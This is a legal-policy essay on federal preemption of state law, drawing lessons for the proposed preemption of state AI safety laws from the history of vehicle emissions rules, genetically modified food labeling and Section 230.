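# Lessons from federal preemption fights over earlier emerging technologies

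## How federal law overrides state law, and what counts as a safety standard

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law, and Congress is deciding whether to preempt state safety laws for artificial intelligence. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Both sides of the debate cite earlier technologies, so it matters whether binding safety rules in those cases came sooner or later, and were stronger or weaker, after the federal government stepped in.

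### Express, field and conflict preemption

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when their own state's law conflicts with it. A preempted state law may never be repealed, but nobody can enforce it. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, distinguishes cases where a court finds Congress's decision to preempt state law in the words of a statute from cases where the court infers that decision from what the statute does.

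Express preemption depends on the wording of the federal statute. If Congress sets a battery standard for delivery drones and bars states from imposing a different one, a state law requiring a fireproof battery case is preempted, even if every manufacturer could easily add the case.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how much state law a federal statute overrides. A ban on state laws "related to" a subject is the broadest. The Supreme Court used such a clause in an airline deregulation statute to stop a state from policing fare advertisements. "Covering" is narrower. Under a railroad statute with that word, federal speed limits displaced state lawsuits over a train's speed, but federal rules on crossings did not displace a claim about inadequate warning devices. "Requirements" normally includes the duties that courts impose through injury lawsuits, but "a law or regulation"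 in a statute on boats did not.

In June 2026 the Court applied one of these phrases in a case about the weedkiller Roundup. John Durnell had developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after using Roundup for about 20 years. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because its maker, Monsanto, had not warned of a cancer risk. The federal pesticide statute forbids states to set labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Seven justices held that the label approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which carried no cancer warning, was the federal requirement and that the jury's verdict added to it. The two dissenters thought federal law required only that the label be adequate, which Missouri law also required.

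Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects companies to invoke it wherever a statute combines federal product approval with a similar clause. The law professor Michael Herz, in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), thinks the ruling depended on one provision of one statute. But the Congressional Research Service points out that when a phrase has a settled meaning in one statute, courts tend to read it the same way in others. A drafter who copies the pesticide clause into a law with a similar approval scheme would therefore probably block state failure-to-warn lawsuits under that law too.

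Field preemption does not require a preemption clause. It applies when a federal scheme is so complete that a court infers Congress left no room for the states. A court might infer this if a federal agency licensed every delivery drone, set its routes, inspected it and fined its operator. Even a state law that repeated the federal registration rule word for word would then be preempted. The Supreme Court has found occupied fields in nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals, among others, but it does not infer one merely because the federal rules are long and detailed. Yet in a nuclear safety case, the Court let stand a punitive damages award to a laboratory worker contaminated with plutonium, partly because Congress had offered people injured in nuclear accidents no federal remedy.

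Conflict preemption covers state laws that contradict or obstruct federal law. In the Court's hypothetical example, federal law bans the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and a state bans the sale of those with less than 8%. No grower can sell an avocado in that state and obey both laws, so the state law is preempted. Real cases are rarely this clear. In an essay in The Regulatory Review, Herz imagines a federal law that requires a 50% cut in emissions and a New York law that requires 75%. A factory that meets the state target also meets the federal one. But Congress may have chosen 50% because it judged a deeper cut too costly, in which case the New York law obstructs that compromise.

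### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

The 50% in that example could be a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. New York's law stands only if it is a floor. One statute can contain both. The federal pesticide law, for example, lets states restrict the sale and use of a product more tightly than the EPA does but forbids them to change its label.

Courts can also find a ceiling that is not stated in the text. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda had been negligent in selling a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among restraint systems, to hold down costs and let the public get used to airbags gradually. The Court blocked the lawsuit because it would defeat that plan. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), regulators had let carmakers choose between two kinds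 of rear seatbelt, but only for minor reasons of design and cost, so the Court let the suit proceed.

*Geier* also showed a weakness in savings clauses, which preserve specified kinds of state law. Under the vehicle safety statute's savings clause, complying with federal standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court agreed that this clause kept the lawsuit outside the statute's express preemption clause, but held the suit preempted because it conflicted with the regulators' plan. A savings clause for injury lawsuits may therefore protect less than its wording suggests.

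Congress can protect state law more firmly. After the 2008 financial crisis, it provided that federal banking law "does not occupy the field in any area of State law", and that a state consumer law is not inconsistent with the new federal act merely because it gives consumers more protection. Domenic Powell quotes both provisions in The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism*, a reply to a call for federal rules that would preempt state regulation of AI and autonomous vehicles.

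A waiver is federal permission for one state to keep a rule that other states may not have. When Congress overrode state limits on vehicle pollution in 1967, it allowed only California to seek a waiver. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), carmakers adapted to two standards but not to more.

A moratorium bars state laws for a set period, with or without a federal rule to replace them. The best-known AI proposal would have stopped states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models and systems, and it included no federal rule. The Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). A moratorium without a federal rule raises a constitutional problem under the anti-commandeering rule, which forbids Congress from ordering states to pass, keep or refrain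 from passing laws.

Suppose a state requires every company releasing a powerful AI model to have an outside laboratory test whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The company must give the state the results 30 days before release. Congress then considers a milder federal requirement, under which the company would run the test itself and keep the results on file.

| What Congress enacts | Fate of the state law | What the company must do |
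| --- | --- | --- |
| The federal test, as a floor | Survives | Run its own test, pay for the outside test and send the state the results |
| The federal test, as a ceiling | Falls | Run its own test and file the results |
| A three-year moratorium with no federal test | Unenforceable for three years | Nothing for three years, then the outside test again |
| A three-year moratorium with the federal test | Unenforceable for three years | Run its own test, then add the outside test when the moratorium ends |

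A waiver could preserve the outside test in this one state, even under the ceiling. A savings clause might let people harmed by the model sue the company, but it would not preserve the test unless it named testing laws.

### When Congress has not been clear

When a statute leaves unclear whether it overrides state law, courts can turn to the presumption against preemption. Under this presumption, judges should not read a federal law as displacing the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". The Supreme Court has called the presumption a cornerstone but has often decided preemption cases without mentioning it. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute has an express preemption clause. By 2023 four federal appeals courts had adopted that view, while a fifth still applied the presumption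 in areas that states have historically regulated.

The Supreme Court's more recent decisions emphasize statutory text. Winston Hencely, a soldier maimed by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan, sued the military contractor that employed the bomber. Lower courts held that federal law preempted such claims in wartime, although no statute said so. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a six-justice majority, rejected that rule and held that a federal restriction that displaces state law must come from the Constitution itself or from a valid statute. Legal Planet's *An Encouraging Signal About Federal Preemption* (2026) took the ruling as a sign that the Court respects state prerogatives. That reading may be somewhat optimistic, since the Roundup decision came two months later, but the two rulings are reasonably consistent because Monsanto had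 a strong preemption clause to rely on and Hencely's opponent had none. Agencies can still displace state law by regulation, but only with power that a statute gives them.

### What counts as a safety standard

For the purpose of comparing these fights, a safety standard is a binding duty on companies to prevent, test for, report or limit a harm. Train speed limits and duties to report accidents qualify. So does a general duty of care that injured people enforce in court, which the Supreme Court treats as a "requirement". Voluntary guidance does not qualify. For example, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation writes guidelines on the security of AI systems, but a company can ignore them without breaking the law. A statute that only empowers an agency to write rules also does not qualify until the agency has written a binding one.

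A replacement standard, in the strict sense, is a binding federal rule on the same risk that the displaced state law addressed. The definition matters because "Congress replaced the state laws with a federal rule" can mean several things. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement, and the history they present supports this fairly well. But one of their examples is the 1978 airline law, which barred state rules on airline rates, routes and services while cutting back the federal ones. The law was a coherent policy for a competitive market, but it added no safety standard.

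### Five facts for each case

Five facts allow a fair comparison between, say, spam and driverless cars:

1. The date on which state law lost its force, whether through a statute, a regulation or a court ruling.
2. The date on which the first binding federal rule on the same risk took effect.
3. Whether that rule was stricter or weaker than the state law.
4. Who may enforce it: a federal agency, state officials, injured people, or some mixture.
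5. What happened to the harm afterwards.

The regulatory gap is the time between when state law is displaced and when the federal rule takes effect, or the date in item 2 minus the date in item 1. If the agency never finishes the rule, the gap stays open. In the earlier example of an invented testing law, Congress displaces the law on March 1, 2027 and tells an agency to write a federal test. The agency issues voluntary guidance in 2028 and a draft rule in 2029, and its final rule binds companies from September 1, 2030. The gap is three years and six months, because neither the guidance nor the draft required anyone to test anything.

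Congress can prevent a gap in regulation when it writes a preemption statute. The federal railroad safety statute, for example, leaves state safety rules in force until a federal regulation or order covers the same subject.

A short gap does not prove a good outcome. Congress could replace the outside laboratory test with the in-house one overnight, which would leave no gap but a weaker rule. Something similar happened to Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Barack Obama signed a statute that barred state labeling requirements in favor of what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a "far weaker" federal standard. They also report a broad expert consensus that such food posed no additional risk, so the weaker standard may not have made anyone less safe. Harm therefore needs its own entry, separate from the strictness of the rule.

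A strict rule does little if the only body allowed to enforce it fails to do so. Before 2008, a federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, stopped states from enforcing consumer protection laws against national banks. Former Illinois attorney general Lisa Madigan later told the commission investigating the 2008 financial crisis that the office had been zealous in thwarting the states and lax in protecting consumers. Powell, in The Regulatory Review, concludes that predatory lending "blossomed" because there were no state enforcers. The account is plausible, but Madigan was a party to the dispute, and Powell's short essay does not separate the effect of preemption from the other causes of the crash.

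The same problem arises with any long gap before a federal rule. An agency may lack staff, nobody may yet know how to test for the danger, or Congress may be deadlocked, and these can delay a rule just as long when states are still free to act. A long gap may also do little harm, for instance if only one state had a law and never enforced it. Blaming preemption for the delay requires evidence of what would have happened without it, such as evidence that the prospect of more state laws was pushing industry to accept a federal standard and that this pressure disappeared once Congress preempted those laws. Showing that preemption also caused harm requires evidence that the preempted state laws would have worked.

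## How state laws can lead Congress to set national rules

A company that faces no regulation usually has little reason to ask for any, but one that faces several different state laws may prefer a single federal rule and lobby Congress for it. If federal safety standards often come about this way, a federal law that blocks state laws before a national standard exists removes one of the main reasons for Congress to write one.

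In *Against Preemption* (2007), the legal scholar Roderick Hills argues that members of Congress tend to avoid divisive questions because they govern such a large and varied population. They leave those questions to agencies and concentrate on helping constituents. A state legislature can break this habit by regulating a business. The business then asks Congress to override the state, and Congress has to debate the question it was avoiding.

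Hills also thinks it matters which side has to ask Congress to act. Business groups have a fairly constant interest in escaping state laws, while the groups that defend those laws are less consistent. If courts read an unclear federal statute as leaving state law alone, business must go to Congress, and it probably will. If courts read the statute as preempting state law, the defenders must go instead, and the issue may never reach Congress's agenda. Hills therefore wants courts to lean against preemption. The argument applies even to badly made state laws, since they could provoke Congress to act just as well as good ones.

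Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985) argued that the car and soft coal industries sought uniform federal air pollution standards because state laws were becoming both inconsistent and stricter. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, call this "defensive preemption". They add that state laws can leave environmentalists dissatisfied too, so both sides end up asking Congress to act.

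### A bargaining example

Suppose four states regulate the same product differently, and complying with each state's rule costs a firm $5 million, for a total of $20 million. A federal rule that replaced all four would cost the firm $12 million, so it could save $8 million by backing that rule. If Congress had already barred the states from regulating the product, the firm would be paying nothing, and the same federal rule would cost it an additional $12 million.

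| Situation | Cost with no federal rule | Cost with the federal rule | The firm's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four differing state rules | $20 million | $12 million | Supports the federal rule |
| Two differing state rules | $10 million | $12 million | Opposes it |
| Congress has already barred state rules | $0 | $12 million | Opposes it |

The firm changes sides when a third state acts, because three rules cost $15 million. If four states are each considering a rule and each has an even chance of passing it, the expected cost is only $10 million, and the firm may prefer to wait. Once the firm has spent the $20 million, a federal rule saves it only what it would have spent on compliance in later years.

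All this assumes that the federal rule is a ceiling. If it were a floor and the states kept their own rules, the firm could pay as much as $32 million. Preemption is what the firm gets in return for accepting federal regulation. Members of Congress have described the trade similarly. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change*, Representatives Dingell and Boucher presented preemption as politically necessary to pass a climate bill. If Congress has already given industry preemption, it has less to offer later in return for industry's acceptance of regulation.

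A temporary moratorium would keep some pressure on the firm, because it would expect the state rules to return. But the firm could also lobby to extend the moratorium, which would be cheaper than a $12 million rule.

### Whether the costs add up

The example assumes that each new state law adds to the firm's costs, but often it doesn't. If the strictest of the four rules also satisfies the other three, the firm can make one product for the whole country and pay $5 million. It would then oppose the $12 million federal rule, but it might well support one costing $2 million, provided that rule overrode the strictest state's rule. So where state laws differ only in strictness, industry is likely to ask Congress for a weaker rule, and uniformity is a secondary benefit.

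Cars offer evidence both that manufacturers will build separate versions for different states and that they will build to one state's standards nationwide. In 1990, a congressional committee distinguished a California car from a "49-state" federal car and worried about the burden of a third version, according to the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*. In 2019, the Stanford publication *& the West* reported that California and the dozen or so states following its emission standards made up about a third of the American car market. Carmakers did not design for different standards, so California's became the national standard in practice. Perhaps separate versions made sense when few other states followed California's standards and stopped making sense as more did.

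The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, observes that industry almost always complains about a patchwork of laws when the state rules are tougher than the federal one. One would expect this if industry's real concern were strictness. But differing state laws do add costs, because two states may require incompatible designs, or each may require its own report and inspection. States can reduce this burden by cooperating. Powell, in The Regulatory Review, cites state bank supervisors, who run a joint system for examining the companies they regulate.

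Companies may also overestimate how many states will follow the first. Decker, in the University of Chicago Law Review, notes that scholars had repeated the fear of multiplying state and local laws, in fields from climate to housing, without analyzing whether it was justified. This may not matter much for Hills's theory, because a company that wrongly expects ten more state laws will still lobby for a federal one.

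### What a ceiling does to later revisions

If Congress does write the standard, whether it is a floor or a ceiling affects how easily anyone can improve it. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that a ceiling is not simply the reverse of a floor. A floor keeps state legislatures and courts involved, and they gather information and weigh evidence differently from a federal agency. A ceiling makes one institution's decision at one time final. Agencies and legislatures can be slow, rely on outdated information or come under the influence of the companies they regulate, and under a ceiling nobody else can correct the result.

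Advocates of free markets defend this finality because it lets manufacturers plan around a single known rule. That is a real benefit, but its value depends on how good the first rule is, and regulators of a young technology have to write that rule when they know least about the risks. The bargaining example shows a further problem, which Buzbee's distinction helps explain. A firm protected by a ceiling has no reason to support a stricter federal rule later, because no state can threaten it with stricter rules of its own.

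States that have lost the power to regulate can still lobby. LeClercq (2025) describes states passing bills to signal their opposition to a federal rule, recruit other states and present a united position to Congress, as in the campaign to change federally mandated daylight saving time. LeClercq considers the strategy promising but not a complete solution. Such bills may persuade Congress, but they don't impose compliance costs that companies would want to escape, so they lack the kind of pressure that Hills describes.

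### The case for national rules

Supporters of early preemption can accept much of this and still object that state laws do damage before Congress acts. Justice Louis Brandeis praised the states as laboratories for "novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country". Issacharoff and Sharkey build their case on the condition that there be no risk to other states in *Backdoor Federalization* (2006). When a state's rule affects people elsewhere (a spillover), those people cannot vote out the legislators responsible.

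Suppose a state with a tenth of the country's drivers requires a device that reduces a kind of smog found only there. The device costs carmakers $100 million, which they recover by raising prices for drivers nationwide. The state's drivers pay $10 million and get $20 million worth of cleaner air, so they gain $10 million, while the country as a whole loses $80 million. Something like this may happen in practice. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives California's emission rules as an example of a state law that raised car prices in every state.

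A large state can set policy for people in other states who had no say in it. Schmitt warns that, without limits on laws aimed at conduct in other states, California or Texas could coerce much of the country into following its lead in the culture wars. Gilman, Morris and colleagues (2025) told the Justice Department in *State Laws with Adverse Effects on Interstate Commerce* that such laws were a "critical and growing threat to the American common market".

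There are also practical arguments for central control. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that it works best where production has large economies of scale, as in commercial aviation or drug development, because one design can serve the whole country. Expertise is also scarce. The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, and few states could assemble a comparable staff for one technology.

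But spillovers can also make states regulate too little. A state may not pay to clean up a river if most of the benefit goes to people downstream in another state. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, considers this the more important problem in practice, at least for pollution.

Johnston also shows how a uniform rule can waste money. In one example, three states have polluted lakes. Cleaning each lake costs $100, and the benefits are $20, $110 and $150. If each state decides for itself, only the second and third clean their lakes, for a combined net gain of $60. If a national majority must choose one policy for all three, it votes to clean every lake, and the country spends $300 for $280 of benefits.

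In *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, published in Democracy Journal, Heather Gerken and James Dawson defend the spillovers themselves. They argue that members of Congress find it easier to leave hard questions to the states than to reach a national compromise, and that spillovers help fill the resulting gap in policy. This is close to Hills's view.

On balance, the arguments from spillovers, scale and expertise make a good case for a federal rule where the product and the market are national. They give weaker support for barring state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. Doing so is justified only if the state laws are worse than no regulation, which requires evidence about the particular laws.

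### Vehicle emissions

California's car pollution rules are probably the best-known case of a state pushing the federal government to act. The state required a ventilation device in cars from the 1961 model year, and continuing pressure from this large market led manufacturers to promise exhaust devices by the 1967 model year, according to EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act*. Carmakers had opposed the state's limits, and after losing, they argued that California was a special case that nobody else needed to copy. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that the industry began calling for national standards only when other states, including New York and Pennsylvania, considered their own.

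Congress authorized federal emission standards in 1965. The National Academies trace that decision mainly to testimony from James Quigley, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Quigley imagined designing engines for different rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania, and told senators, "You would go out of your mind." The department issued its first standards in March 1966, for the 1968 model year. According to the blog Automobile and American Life (2019), the department based them on California's limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide.

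The 1965 act did not settle whether states could keep their own standards, and by 1967 several were preparing to follow California. In BloombergQuint's *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment* (2018), the political scientist David Vogel says the auto industry "panicked" when New York discussed its own rules, and asked for federal standards that would bind every state. Congress agreed but exempted California. A House committee had removed the exemption, but California's delegation united across party lines and the full House restored it by a wide margin, according to Stanford's *California's Vehicle Emissions Fight Continues 50-Year Struggle*. The final act allowed a waiver for any state that had adopted emission standards, other than crankcase standards, before March 30, 1966, and California was the only state that qualified.

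This case does well on the measures set out earlier. It left essentially no regulatory gap, because the department had issued its standards before Congress displaced the states' power to set their own. The federal rule also started from the strictest state's limits rather than setting weaker ones.

The waiver then let California test stricter rules. In 1973 EPA head William Ruckelshaus allowed the state to enforce standards that led carmakers to install catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Carmakers had said the technology was neither effective nor available. Ruckelshaus reasoned that starting in California would keep up momentum while limiting the risks of a national introduction, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. An article at Resilience, whose writer also wrote a book on Los Angeles smog, argues that without California the converter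 would have developed more slowly and the air would have stayed dirtier for years. This is plausible, although the article also credits the 1970 Clean Air Act with a key role.

The 1967 act was a ceiling for the other 49 states, and Congress came to regret part of it. Many states were struggling to meet federal air quality targets by the legal deadlines, yet they could not require cleaner cars. In 1977 a House committee concluded that the preemption clause "prevents effective protection of public health". Congress then let other states adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly. It also gave California more flexibility by requiring the state's rules to be at least as protective as the federal ones only as a whole, so California could pair a looser limit on one pollutant with a tighter limit on another. These changes came ten years after the act, and they fit Buzbee's worry about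 ceilings fairly well.

It is harder to show that state laws caused the federal ones. Public concern about car pollution was spreading nationally, and Congress had already directed federal officials to develop air quality criteria in 1962, so it might eventually have regulated cars anyway. But the industry changed its position as other states took up the issue, which suggests that state action at least made the federal rule come sooner.

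Johnston explains the broader Clean Air Act of 1970 differently. Here too, states acted first, with heavily developed states already regulating air pollution. Companies and workers in those states joined environmentalists in supporting federal minimum standards because the standards imposed costs on less developed states that competed with them for industry. The companies wanted to burden their competitors rather than escape state law. Johnston's theory seems to fit factories, which can move, better than cars, which manufacturers sell nationwide.

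### Labels on genetically modified food

Vermont's labeling law led to federal action even faster, but the result was much weaker. No other state had a labeling requirement in force when the law took effect in 2016, but Fu and Phillips-Robins doubt that food companies were mainly worried about one small state. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states passed similar ones, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending. Companies also disliked the label itself, which many critics thought would confuse shoppers.

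The companies had good reason to want a federal rule and even better reason to want a mild one, which Congress gave them. The weak federal standard replaced Vermont's strong labeling law, but it also covered people in states that had never passed one. Without Vermont's law, Congress might have done nothing. State pressure can therefore make a federal standard more likely without making it as strict as the state law that prompted it.

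The difference from the car case is probably due partly to the underlying risk. Smog was visibly harming people, and California's supporters could point to that harm. Defenders of Vermont's law had less bargaining power because experts broadly agreed that the food was safe.

### When state pressure produces a federal law

From these and other cases, Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to act after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. At that stage, supporters of regulation can strike a deal with companies that would rather accept one federal rule than face more state laws. Food manufacturers followed this pattern with nutrition labels. The resulting laws have typically had bipartisan support and rarely prevent states from regulating an entire policy area.

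This also helps explain why Congress has usually set a federal rule when it preempts state law. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that working out the federal rule often clarifies which state powers Congress should remove. If Congress preempts first, it has to choose those powers without knowing what rule will replace state law.

Their history consists mostly of cases in which Congress did act, so it cannot show how often state laws multiply and Congress does nothing. Climate policy is a prominent example. In 2007 DeShazo and Freeman saw both industry and environmentalists turning to Congress, and expected a federal law with a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of pollution permits. Seven years later, Johnston explained that no such law had passed because most states relied heavily on coal or natural gas for electricity and stood to lose from one, at least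 in the short and medium term.

By 2014, Freeman had become more pessimistic about Congress. Freeman and Spence (2014) wrote in *Old Statutes, New Problems* that it was more ideologically polarized than at any time in the modern regulatory era, which made legislation ever harder to pass. State laws can give companies a reason to want a federal rule, but Congress may still lack the votes to pass one. If Congress deadlocks before it has preempted any state laws, those laws remain in force, but if it deadlocks after imposing a moratorium on them, companies face neither state nor federal rules until the moratorium ends.

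## Internet liability and taxes: states barred with no federal standard put in place

In the 1990s Congress twice barred states from acting on internet issues and did not create a federal safety standard. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects websites from most state-law claims over what their users post. The Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) stopped states from taxing internet access. Supporters of preempting state AI laws cite both laws as successes, but only Section 230 displaced law that protected people from harm.

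### How Section 230 works

In traditional libel law, a newspaper is liable for a libel it prints because it chooses what to print, while a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in the book. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop because CompuServe did not review material before it appeared.

Four years later, an anonymous user of CompuServe's rival Prodigy accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud in a stock offering. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court held that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and moderators who could delete posts. Moderating its boards therefore increased a service's risk of liability.

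*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) cites these rulings as an example of legal conflict between states pushing Congress to act. This is only partly right, because both cases arose in New York, and Congress was mainly worried that the rulings discouraged moderation.

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote the response, which became law in February 1996. It has three main provisions:

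- Under subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.
- Under subsection (c)(2), a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".
- Under subsection (e)(3), states may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but "no liability may be imposed" under state or local laws that are inconsistent with it.

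Suppose a user of a neighborhood forum falsely accuses a plumber of theft. The plumber can still sue the user. If the plumber sues the forum, (c)(1) stops the court from treating the forum as the publisher of the accusation, and (e)(3) makes that protection override state libel law. If the forum deletes the plumber's angry reply, (c)(2) protects the deletion too.

The original House bill had only the sentence preserving consistent state laws, according to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Congress added the rest of (e)(3), including the sentence overriding state law, when the House and Senate merged their bills. It was among changes that the conference report called "minor modifications".

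Congress left out a federal standard on purpose. One of its stated aims was an internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Other parts of the Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors. The Supreme Court struck down those parts in 1997 on free speech grounds, while internet companies' protection from liability remained. Even if the federal duty to minors had survived, it would not have been a replacement standard for libel, which is a different risk.

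### How the courts widened it

Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack. It listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the advertisement, but new ones appeared. Zeran sued for negligence, arguing that AOL, once warned, had at least the duties of a bookshop, which can be liable for defamatory material it knowingly sells.

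In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the federal appeals court in Virginia disagreed. It held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so (c)(1) covered both. It also reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would remove almost anything people complained about. Section 230 therefore blocked state claims over a service's decisions to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter what users wrote.

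Most other courts followed *Zeran*. In 2020, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that they had read the law too broadly and that the text may leave a distributor's duties in place. Both readings are defensible because the statute never mentions distributors. But Congress did not clearly choose between them, and that choice determined whether people like Zeran had any claim against a company that knew about the harm.

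Section 230 also blocked laws that states wrote specifically for the internet. In 2012 and 2013 Washington, Tennessee and New Jersey passed laws to punish websites that carried sex advertisements featuring minors. Backpage, the largest site of this kind, sued, and federal judges blocked all three laws, partly because of Section 230. The judges also found likely First Amendment violations, so the laws might have failed even without Section 230.

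Section 230 has always exempted federal criminal law, intellectual property law and communications privacy law. In copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) lets a site that hosts users' files avoid paying damages for infringing ones only if it removes them promptly after a valid complaint. Zeran had wanted AOL to have a similar duty.

### The federal duties that came later

Congress never attached a general duty of care to Section 230. In 1998 it added a requirement that internet providers tell customers about parental control tools, which is a duty to inform rather than to protect. A separate 1998 law required online services to report child sexual abuse images they learned of, but not to search for them.

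The first large change came in April 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The act made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also let victims bring federal trafficking claims against websites and let states prosecute websites for conduct that would violate the federal trafficking or prostitution provisions.

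FOSTA's measurable benefits appear small. Federal agents used older statutes to seize Backpage five days before the president signed the law. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once. They already had other charges that worked, such as racketeering and money laundering. The office also reported that the market had scattered across many sites, some of which moved abroad, making it harder for investigators to gather evidence. FOSTA's effect on the market is hard to separate from the effect of losing Backpage.

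The law also had drawbacks. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements before FOSTA took effect, citing the risk of liability. In a 2020 survey by the sex worker group Hacking//Hustling, about a third of online respondents reported more violence from clients after the law passed. The sample was small and self-selected, so it is weak evidence of how common this was, but it is consistent with the concern that sex workers lost ways of screening clients. Victims have also struggled to use their new right to sue. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit required them to show that the website's own conduct violated the federal trafficking law.

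The Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the requirement, and victims cannot sue a platform for violating it.

| Harm from users' posts | First federal duty on platforms specific to the harm | Time since Section 230 became law | Who enforces the duty |
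| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child sexual abuse images | Reporting known images, 1998 | Under 3 years | Federal government |
| Sex trafficking | FOSTA, 2018 | 22 years | Federal and state prosecutors, victims |
| Intimate images posted without consent | Removal within 48 hours, 2026 | 30 years | FTC |
| Libel | None | Almost 31 years so far | Nobody |

Not all of these figures measure delays caused by preemption. Few states had laws against posting intimate images before 2013, and states could always prosecute the person who posted them. For trafficking, it is probably fairer to count from 2012, when a judge first blocked a state law aimed at Backpage. That gives a regulatory gap of just under six years. Federal criminal law also applied to traffickers and their accomplices throughout.

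The politics fit Hills's theory about who has to ask Congress to act. Platforms were content with Section 230, so trafficking victims and state attorneys general had to persuade Congress to change it. They eventually succeeded, but trafficking is a crime that nobody defends in public. People harmed by libel or ordinary harassment have had no comparable success.

### Lawsuits over product design

Plaintiffs have found a partial way around Section 230 by suing over a platform's design instead of its users' posts. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit against Snap by the parents of young men who died in a high-speed car crash. The parents argued that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed encouraged reckless driving, a claim that did not depend on what anyone posted.

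The line between design and content is often unclear, and platforms won two important appeals in 2025. The Fourth Circuit, which decided *Zeran*, rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the gunman who killed nine people at a church in Charleston. The Ninth Circuit rejected a design claim against the dating app Grindr by a user who was 15 when adult men he met through the app assaulted him. In both cases the judges thought the claim was really about publishing other people's information.

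Juries were more sympathetic in 2026. On March 25, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child through addictive design (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million. Meta argued that Section 230 barred the case because the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

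In a larger case, state attorneys general accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and of hiding the risks. The trial judge found that Section 230 placed "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims but let many of them continue. Meta appealed before trial, arguing that Section 230 gave it a right not to face trial.

The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on August 10, 2026. It held that Section 230 provides only a defense to liability, which a company can still raise on appeal after losing, and not immunity from suit, which a trial would destroy. It called the second sentence of Section 230(e)(3) "simply a preemption provision". The court did not decide which design claims Section 230 blocks. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 2,400 lawsuits could proceed.

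Meta settled with 47 states on August 26, about a week into the trial. Under the proposed deal, it would pay $17 billion, cap children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours, check ages more reliably and strengthen parental controls (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The payments would be spread over ten years (Ruwitch, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). They would average less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year, so the design changes may matter more than the money.

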